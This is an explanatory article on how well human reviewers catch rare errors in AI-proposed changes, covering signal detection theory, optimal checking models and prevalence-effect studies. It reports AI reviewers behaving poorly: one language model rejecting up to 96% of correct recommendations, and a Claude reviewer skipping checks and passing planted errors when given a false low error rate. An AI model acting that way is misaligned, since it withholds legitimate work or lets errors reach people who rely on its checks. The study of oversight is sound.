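# Human oversight of AI-proposed changes when most suggestions are correct

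## What is a person asked to do when approving a change proposed by AI?

Human oversight of AI often means that a person approves or rejects each change an AI system proposes. As these systems improve, the person sees mostly correct suggestions, and the wrong ones become rare and possibly harder to find.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little step-by-step instruction, to tidy its customer database. The agent reads recent emails and invoices and suggests 100 edits, such as a new phone number, a corrected postcode or the merger of two duplicate entries. All but two are correct. One of the errors would give a customer the delivery address of someone else with the same surname. An employee must approve each edit before the software writes it to the database, but she does not know how many are wrong, if any.

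Each of the 100 edits is a *proposal*, a single change that an AI system suggests and a person may approve, amend or reject. A proposal takes effect only with the employee's approval, called the *sign-off*. The database is an example of *stored information*, which is anything that people or machines keep for later use, such as a code repository, a medical record, a wiki, or the notes that an AI agent saves for its own future tasks. The *error share*, q, is the fraction of proposals that are wrong. Here it is 2 in 100, or 0.02, and it falls as the AI improves.

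Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, 2026, an automated check would replace these prompts in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the user either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change the action's details.

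A sign-off can prevent harm only if it comes in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which surveys AI agents in digital and physical settings, classes a request that follows an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Timing alone is not enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A working "reject" button gives the employee power over the edit, but she still needs to know which address is right and keep her attention on the list.

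### The four outcomes of a review

A proposal is either right or wrong, and the employee either approves it or objects, so every review has one of four outcomes.

| | Employee approves | Employee rejects or alters |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is wrong** | Escaped error | Caught error |
| **Proposal is right** | Correct approval | False rejection |

The *catch rate* is the fraction of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the *miss rate* is the remainder. The *false-rejection rate* is the fraction of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects or wrongly alters. In the database case, the catch rate is calculated from the two wrong proposals and the false-rejection rate from the 98 correct ones, so one missed error lowers the catch rate by 50 percentage points, while one false rejection raises the false-rejection rate by about one percentage point.

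Rejecting a correct change also does harm. If the employee turns down a correct phone number, the old one stays in the database, and the next colleague who rings the customer gets no answer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework paper, that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

### Discrimination and criterion

A reviewer may miss an error because she cannot tell it from a correct edit. She may also reasonably suspect an error and still approve the change, because she objects only when nearly certain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates these two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

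The theory assumes that each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong proposals arouse more on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct ones look odd. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong proposals arouse and the average for correct ones. The *criterion*, written c, is the level of suspicion above which she objects, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A high c means that she needs strong evidence of an error before she objects, and a negative c means that she objects readily.

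Both quantities follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

For a rate p, z(p) is the point on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas are exact only if suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for wrong and for correct proposals, which is a simplification.

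Suppose two employees, Ines and Paul, review the same kind of edits. Ines catches 80% of the errors and falsely rejects 10% of the correct edits (z values of 0.84 and −1.28), so her d′ is about 2.1 and her c about 0.2. Paul catches 60% and falsely rejects 2.5% (z values of 0.25 and −1.96), so his d′ is about 2.2 and his c about 0.85. Paul misses twice as many errors as Ines, yet he is no worse at telling right from wrong. Teaching him more about the customers would therefore not address the reason he misses more. He would catch more errors if he objected on weaker suspicion, but he would also reject more correct edits.

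If 20 of 1,000 proposed edits are wrong, Ines approves 4 of the wrong ones and rejects 98 correct ones. Paul approves 8 wrong edits and rejects about 25 correct ones. Which reviewer serves the company better depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Experiments show that the criterion can shift while discrimination stays much the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups that saw an AI recommendation had lower criteria than the group without AI, so they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between groups. The participants judged word puzzles, not AI proposals, so the result applies to sign-off only by analogy.

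*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, although its reviewers were language models, not people. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and the researchers varied how much detail the models saw about the checks behind each recommendation. The models caught nearly every error at every level of detail, but the most susceptible model's false-rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. Measuring only caught errors would have missed this rise.

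Papers differ on what the sign of c means. Chen and colleagues count rejecting an error as a hit, as in the formulas above, so a negative c means the reviewer rejects readily. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, a negative c means the person accepts readily.

### Four explanations for a missed error

Suppose now that the employee approves the wrong delivery address. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

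The employee may have missed the address because errors were rare. People tend to miss a larger fraction of targets when targets seldom occur, which is called the *prevalence effect*. If this is what happened, the employee would have been more likely to notice the address had 20 of the 100 edits been wrong, and it would not matter whether a machine or a colleague had proposed them.

She may also trust the machine too much, in two ways. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, as when the employee does not open the customer's email because the agent is usually right. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. For example, she opens the email, sees a different address, and still approves the agent's change. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues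 (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to do a good job, though this is a recollection rather than a measurement. The interviewees also checked less when little was at stake, which may be sensible.

A third possibility is that she has been reviewing edits for too long. People detect less as they spend more time on a monitoring task, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*, and the wrong address might be edit number 93. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and whose mind wanders because nothing happens. Approving a list is somewhat different because every edit demands a response. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software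 practitioners handle permission requests from AI agents, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Finally, the error may not be visible in what the employee sees. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. If the screen shows the old and new addresses but not the email behind the change, a wrong edit looks like an ordinary change of address. For errors of this kind, d′ is close to zero even when the reviewer is fresh and sceptical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims more generally that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents.

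In a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and often felt highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect they already had, so a lack of information doesn't explain every miss. The study compared types of defect, so it doesn't show what would happen if one type became rarer.

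A better AI model changes all of these conditions at once. When the error share falls from 20% to 2%, errors become rarer, reviewers have more reason to trust the system, they review longer runs of correct changes, and the remaining errors may well be the hardest to notice. Any of the four explanations could therefore account for a lower catch rate after an upgrade. Measuring discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) helps somewhat to separate them, but discrimination will be low both for a reviewer who skips the email because she trusts the agent and for one who never had access to it.

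An experiment can do better by varying one condition and holding the others fixed. Researchers can change the number of wrong proposals without changing what they tell reviewers about the source, or tell one group that the proposals came from a machine and another that the same proposals came from a colleague. They can place equally difficult errors early and late in a session, or show the underlying email to only half of the reviewers. Such experiments often leave out workplace productivity targets. Gaube and colleagues point out that these targets can reward rapid acceptance, and an employee under one may knowingly approve a doubtful edit.

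### Why an approval rate is ambiguous

The figure that a company can most easily obtain is the share of proposals that its reviewers approve, since the software logs every click. This approval rate depends on the error share as well as on the reviewer:

approval rate = (1 − q) × (1 − false-rejection rate) + q × miss rate

When q is 0.02, the last term is at most 0.02. Whether the employee catches all of the wrong proposals or none of them therefore changes the approval rate by at most two percentage points.

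Neither approval rate nor overall accuracy is a good guide to how well someone reviews. If 98 of the 100 edits are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. An employee who reads nothing and rejects two edits at random also approves 98%, but would miss both errors in about 96 of every 100 such batches. An employee who approves everything makes the right decision on 98% of the edits, while Ines, who catches four errors in five, is right on only about 90% because she also rejects some correct edits.

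The same ambiguity affects figures from real use. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and concludes that many of them click through by reflex. It also grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. This weakens the inference considerably, because careful users would also approve 97% if about 3% of the commands deserved refusal. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to object. However, people reject plans over taste and priorities as well as errors, so the difference between the two rates cannot be attributed to attention alone. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace the prompts by default.

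An approval rate becomes informative once somebody knows which proposals were wrong, because the share of wrong proposals that people approved is the miss rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports this rate for agent actions that the researchers had classed as overreach. When prompted about these actions, participants approved 40% in one condition, 46% in another, and 67% in the condition where they had written their own permission rules. The study does not treat the higher figure as an effect of writing rules, because participants in that group saw only the actions that their rules had sent to a prompt.

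The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from oversight that is a procedural formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources. Such tests take even more resources when errors are rare. If 100 edits contain two errors, the employee's catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To observe her on 50 naturally occurring errors, the company would need about 2,500 proposals, and somebody would have to establish independently which of them were wrong.

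## How should a careful reviewer behave as errors become rarer?

When wrong proposals become rarer, a careful reviewer should usually miss a larger fraction of them, because she must weigh the harm of a missed error against the harm of rejecting correct changes and the time that checking takes. Two simple models show how far the miss rate should rise. In one, the reviewer decides how much suspicion justifies an objection, and in the other, she decides how long to look. Both models describe a rational reviewer, so they give a standard for judging what people do in experiments.

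### The best threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory treats the reviewer's discrimination (d′) as fixed, so she can choose only her criterion (c), the level of suspicion at which she objects. Suppose that one of the edits to the customer database looks somewhat odd to the employee. She should object if

probability that it is wrong × cost of an escaped error > probability that it is right × cost of a false rejection

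The probability that the edit is wrong depends partly on how common wrong edits are. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often wrong edits look this odd than correct ones do. Rearranging the inequality shows that she should object when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − q) / q] × (cost of a false rejection / cost of an escaped error)

If suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, this threshold corresponds to the criterion

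c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give both formulas in a more general form. As errors become rarer, (1 − q)/q grows, and the reviewer needs stronger evidence before she objects.

The effect is large. The table below uses d′ = 2, which is close to the values for Ines and Paul, and assumes that an escaped error and a false rejection are equally harmful.

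| Error share (q) | Best miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 proposals | False rejections per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 54% | 54 | 16 |
| 2% | 83% | 17 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 0.5 |

The best miss rate rises from 16% to 90%, but the number of escaped errors falls from 79 to 9 because there are far fewer errors to miss. A company that tracked only the miss rate would think its review had gotten much worse, even though fewer errors were reaching its database.

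The table also shows that the ideal reviewer adds little when errors are rare and do little harm. At an error share of 1%, approving all 1,000 proposals would let 10 errors through, while the ideal reviewer would make about 9.5 mistakes, counting both missed errors and rejected correct edits. A more suspicious reviewer could easily do worse than no reviewer at all. At an error share of 2%, a reviewer with a criterion of 1 instead of the best value of 1.95 would catch half of the 20 errors but also reject about 22 correct edits. She would make about 32 mistakes, compared with 20 if she approved everything.

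People often stay too close to the neutral criterion of zero, which Locke and Robinson call conservatism. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13. Reviewers with the same habit would miss fewer rare errors than if they followed the table, but would reject more correct proposals.

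### When an escaped error does more harm

The assumption that both mistakes do equal harm is often wrong. In the customer database, a false rejection may leave an old phone number in place, while an escaped error may send a customer's delivery to a stranger. If an escaped error is 50 times as harmful as a false rejection and the error share is 2%, β is 49/50, the best criterion is almost exactly zero, and the best miss rate returns to about 16%.

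| Error share (q) | Best miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 proposals | False rejections per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.8 | 415 |
| 10% | 3% | 3.2 | 399 |
| 2% | 16% | 3.1 | 158 |
| 1% | 26% | 2.6 | 89 |

This higher catch rate comes with more false rejections. At an error share of 2%, the reviewer catches about 17 of the 20 errors but also rejects 158 correct edits, so only about one rejection in ten is justified. If the AI improves from an error share of 10% to 1%, the number of errors that escape hardly changes, and the reviewer mostly benefits by making fewer false rejections. The fewest errors escape at an error share of 50%, but only because the reviewer then also rejects 83% of the correct edits.

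There is evidence that people detect rare targets more reliably when the stakes are higher. In *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), Koch and Perona asked participants to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene. They varied how often the object appeared and what participants gained or lost by detecting or missing it. Participants were more likely to miss the object when it was rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. A model in which people maximise their reward accurately predicted the results in every condition.

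Koch and Perona argue that earlier studies found people less rational because those studies ignored how people perceive the value of rewards. This view is in tension with the conservatism that Locke and Robinson describe, so it is unclear how closely people follow the formula. Searching a picture also differs from judging an AI's proposal, so applying the result to sign-off is an inference.

The calculation may overstate how well the reviewer can do, because it holds fixed her ability to tell errors from correct edits. Suppose a better AI leaves subtler errors and d′ drops to 1. If 2% of proposals are wrong and missing an error is still 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct edit, the best she can do is miss 30% of the errors and reject about 310 correct edits in every 1,000 proposals. The calculation also ignores her time, although looking at 1,000 proposals for half a minute each takes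 more than eight hours.

### Checking as a search that costs time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) focuses on the reviewer's time. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, who acknowledges substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, including in drafting the text and writing the analysis code. Much of the mathematics comes from the US Navy's wartime research on search.

Suppose that a proposal contains an error and that finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average. A reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability

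1 − e^(−V/κ)

Looking for κ minutes finds the error 63% of the time, twice as long finds it 86% of the time, and three times as long 95%. Each extra minute therefore achieves less than the one before. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that escapes costs somebody D minutes later on. (Lijo writes this later cost as c, the letter that already stands for the criterion here.)

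At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each one she finds saves D − R minutes. A minute of checking saves more than a minute only if q(D − R)/κ is greater than 1. Checking therefore pays only when the error share is above

q† = κ / (D − R)

When the error share q is above q†, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to q†. This takes κ ln(q/q†) minutes. She needs longer when the error share is higher, but she stops at the same remaining risk. Errors therefore escape in a share q† of proposals, and a better AI doesn't lower that share while q stays above q†.

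In Lijo's worked example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes. This makes q† 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give the following.

| Error share (q) | Best checking time per proposal | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
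| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

As the error share falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer spends 17 fewer minutes on each proposal, but her miss rate rises from 3% to 85%, so the same number of errors escape into the stored information. Fewer escape only once the error share drops below q†, where she is right to stop checking altogether. Above q†, making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If the average search took 2.5 minutes instead of 5, q† would halve, and about 4 errors per 1,000 proposals would escape instead of 8.5.

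A single database edit is a smaller task than Lijo's example. Suppose all the times are a tenth as long, so finding a wrong address takes half a minute on average, correcting it takes one minute, and a misdirected parcel takes an hour to deal with. The threshold q† stays at 0.85%. With two errors in 100 edits, the employee should then spend about 26 seconds on each edit, or 43 minutes on the batch. On average she would miss slightly less than one of the two errors.

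### What over-trust costs

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error share. Suppose instead that she believes it to be m times lower than it is. As long as she still checks a little, she spends κ ln m fewer minutes looking, and m times as many errors escape. Once the later costs are included, Lijo shows that she loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per proposal on average. Take an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who thinks it is wrong 1% of the time. In Lijo's example she checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, so she appears to work much faster. But she lets through 85 errors per 1,000 proposals instead of 8.5, and the net loss is 33.5 minutes per proposal.

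Trusting the AI too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who believes the error share is ten times higher than it is wastes about 7 minutes per proposal. Too much trust also does less harm when errors are rare. At a true error share of 2%, a reviewer who wrongly believes it is 0.2% skips checking and loses only about 2.5 minutes per proposal, because there are few errors to find. Too much trust does the most harm when the AI is considerably worse than its reputation, as may happen when an agent that has done well on routine edits starts on an unfamiliar kind of record.

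### The assumptions behind the formulas

The exact results depend on the assumptions that each proposal contains at most one error that matters, detection follows the exponential curve, and repairs introduce no new errors. In the model, the reviewer minimises total expected time, including time later spent on escaped errors, even if somebody else spends it. She also decides in advance how long to look and does not stop at the first problem. The model leaves out false rejections, one of the two kinds of error in signal detection.

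The finding that the number of escaped errors stays constant depends more on the model's assumptions than the conclusion about over-trust does. When Lijo tried two other detection curves, the number of escaped errors changed with the error share. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, the share of proposals with an escaped error is 0.60% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape as the AI improves. But whatever the shape of the detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error share checks for no longer than one who knows it, and lets through at least as many errors.

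A reviewer can also run out of things to check. If a proposal has only nine facts to verify, a reviewer who verifies all nine may catch every error, so the 0.85% risk does not remain. Many database edits are like this. The employee either opens the email that contains the address or does not, so it makes little sense to describe her effort as 42%.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 sessions with AI systems. In the main tests, a Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs and none in the others. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of briefs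 contained an error (27/600).

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error share, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common, but in 96% of these reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error share of 2%, it looked up nothing in three in four reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check cost nearly the same, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them.

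Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error share of 30% but told it the share was 3%. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the correct share. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Based on the time values in its instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later harm. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

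Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors because it had not looked up those lines. In a person, this would be automation complacency rather than automation bias.

As Lijo points out, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested a single reviewing model whose instructions stated the costs, whereas an employee is given no such figures and her attention varies. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare errors. At an error share of 2%, none of the drafts contained a planted error, and at 5% only one did, so it could not measure a miss rate at either share.

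### The reviewer's costs and the organisation's

The instructions in Lijo's experiment made the AI reviewer count the later harm in full. An employee may bear only part of it, because the colleague who handles complaints deals with the misdirected parcel. Suppose that in Lijo's example the reviewer bears a tenth of the later harm, 60 minutes instead of 600. Her threshold for checking is then an error share of 10% (5/50). At an error share of 2%, she would rationally check nothing, while the company would want her to spend more than four minutes on each proposal.

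*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a more general model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. She chooses what is best for her, but success and failure usually matter more to the institution than to her. A small difference in her skill can make her switch abruptly from doing the task herself to delegating it. If she is poor at spotting the AI's errors, a more capable AI can make the institution worse off, because it becomes good enough for her to stop doing the work herself but may still be less reliable than she was, and she checks little of what it produces. None of this requires bias or fatigue, though overestimating the AI widens the range of workers for whom it happens.

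Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on 38 chest X-ray cases that one clinician read both with and without AI. Without AI, the clinician fully matched the expert labels on 44.7% of the cases, and the AI alone did so on 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and fully matched the labels on 39.5%. In the model's terms, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to connect data to their model, not as a test of it, and one clinician's figures could easily be due to chance. A person who only signs off on proposals also cannot choose to do the whole task by hand, but she can still choose whether to check a proposal before approving it.

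Experiments show that how much people check depends on the effort and reward involved. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one of four exits. In most of the studies, the suggestion was wrong 20% of the time. When the AI gave only its suggested exit, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes, where checking took more work, than in small ones. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the AI's route, which made it easy to see where the route crossed a wall. A written list of turns, which took effort to follow, had no such effect.

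In one of the studies, 114 participants received a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. These results are direct evidence that people check an AI's suggestions more when checking is easier or more is at stake. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not compare different AI error rates, so their results do not show what happens as errors become rarer.

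### When a higher miss rate is a failure

A rising miss rate is therefore a failure only when the reviewer checks less, or demands more evidence before objecting, than the stakes warrant. She may do this because she overestimates the AI, because her mistakes harm other people rather than her, or because nobody has told her how much harm they do. When errors are rare, she can also hardly learn the error share from experience. In Lijo's example, she would have to check 352 proposals in a row and find them all correct to show with 95% confidence that the AI's error share had fallen below the threshold.

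A fall in d′ does not prove neglect either, because a reviewer who sensibly spends less time on each proposal also sees less of the evidence. To tell good judgement from neglect, a company needs to know how long errors take to find and how much harm they do when reviewers miss them.

Suppose that 2% of the edits are wrong, and that the employee spends 26 seconds on each edit and misses 42% of the wrong addresses. If a misdirected parcel takes an hour to put right, this is the best use of her time. If the parcels contain medicines and each mistake takes 50 hours to put right, she should spend almost two and a half minutes on each edit, and miss fewer than 1% of the errors.

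## Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

In laboratory searches without machine advice, people usually miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare. This is mostly because they need more evidence before they report a target (a shift in the criterion, c), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stays about the same. They also tend to stop searching sooner. The effect can disappear or reverse when people never learn whether their answers were right, which matters for sign-off because an employee who approves a wrong address may hear nothing about it for weeks.

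In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. After each picture, participants said whether it contained a tool and learned whether they were right. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lowest rate, each participant searched 2,000 pictures, 20 of which contained a tool.

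Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people stop looking too early. Each time people correctly answer "no tool", they have a little more reason to hurry, until they give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a tool.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. The same 20 threats appeared in a set of either 40 bags or 1,000. Volunteers missed about 20% of the threats in the smaller set and about 40% in the larger one.

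Radiologists show a similar pattern at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Reading cases for a study differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

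People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference. In the customer database, 2% of the edits may be wrong while one particular mistake, such as confusing two customers with the same surname, turns up once in several thousand. The employee could be alert to wrong postcodes and still miss that mistake.

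*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* did find an increase, and it was present for threatening targets as well as neutral ones. The larger rewards in Koch and Perona's experiment restored detection, so rewarding people for finding a target may work better than relying on its threatening appearance.

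### Discrimination or criterion?

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and measured accuracy and speed. People's decision criterion (how readily they reported a target) shifted with prevalence, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not. Prevalence also affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but it had no such effect on the time they took to report a target.

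To explain this, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence changes two separate thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and how long the person searches before giving up. A careful reviewer sets the same two thresholds. Suppose an edit gives a customer's address as "Flat 12" but the customer's email says "Flat 2". A reviewer whose threshold for objecting is too strict sees both and assumes the customer mistyped. A reviewer who gives up too early stops before reaching the flat number.

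The largest synthesis of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the conclusion that people use a stricter criterion when targets are rare. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a condition with rare targets (1–30% of trials) and one with targets in about half the trials. The criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), where positive values mean poorer discrimination when targets are rare. A small loss of discrimination is therefore possible, but a large average loss is unlikely.

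The figure of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The estimate also leaves out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because they lacked the necessary data. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when the gap in prevalence was wider, but no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

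Researchers disagree about which of the two thresholds matters more. According to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, people often look directly at a rare target without identifying it, and they are also more likely to look at each object only once, if at all. That suggests both thresholds matter. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a 2024 paper on moving displays, attributes the effect in those displays to the evidence people need about each item, not to people ending their search early.

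A third explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of either 10% or 50%, and attribute most misses of rare targets to it. Mind wandering is hard to distinguish from a strict criterion. A person who isn't paying attention answers "absent" whatever is on the screen, which lowers both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. The formulas partly count this as a higher criterion, even though the person never weighed the evidence. Asking such a reviewer to object on weaker suspicion would do little good.

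### Are the misses just hasty key presses?

Someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again out of habit, even after seeing a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by letting people take back an answer.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool in pictures of 3 to 18 objects. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures, depending on the block. Half the participants could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

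| Prevalence of tools | Misses, no correction possible | Misses, before corrections | Misses, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns show the same ten people. At the lowest prevalence, they corrected well over half of their misses without being told they were wrong, so they must have noticed the tool but pressed the wrong key. After these corrections, the three prevalence levels no longer differed to a statistically significant degree. But with only ten people, and 20 tools each at the lowest level, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

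Habitual key presses explain much less in harder searches. Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that in a study by Wolfe's group, miss rates stayed relatively high even when participants got "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. They suggest several reasons this result might not be conclusive. For example, participants may have delayed starting their search to avoid a penalty. In later experiments with difficult displays, people missed targets more often when they were rare, even though the researchers both slowed them down and let them correct their answers.

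Clicking "approve" 98 times out of 100 could create the same habit. An undo button would then help an employee who notices the wrong address just as she clicks, but not one who never opened the customer's email.

### When people widen the category instead

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported the opposite of the prevalence effect. They showed people coloured dots between blue and purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the session, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Levari and colleagues named this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

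An employee who behaved like this would become pickier as the AI improved. With no wrong addresses left to find, she might start rejecting edits that write "St" for "Street". Her criterion would fall, so she would reject more acceptable edits but miss no more of the real errors than before.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that both effects can occur in the same task (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and after that only 10% did. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as the prevalence effect predicts, and more when they didn't. d′ changed little in either condition.

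Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only how often they have answered "blue". When they rarely give that answer, they may suspect that they are being too strict and start giving it more readily. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter.

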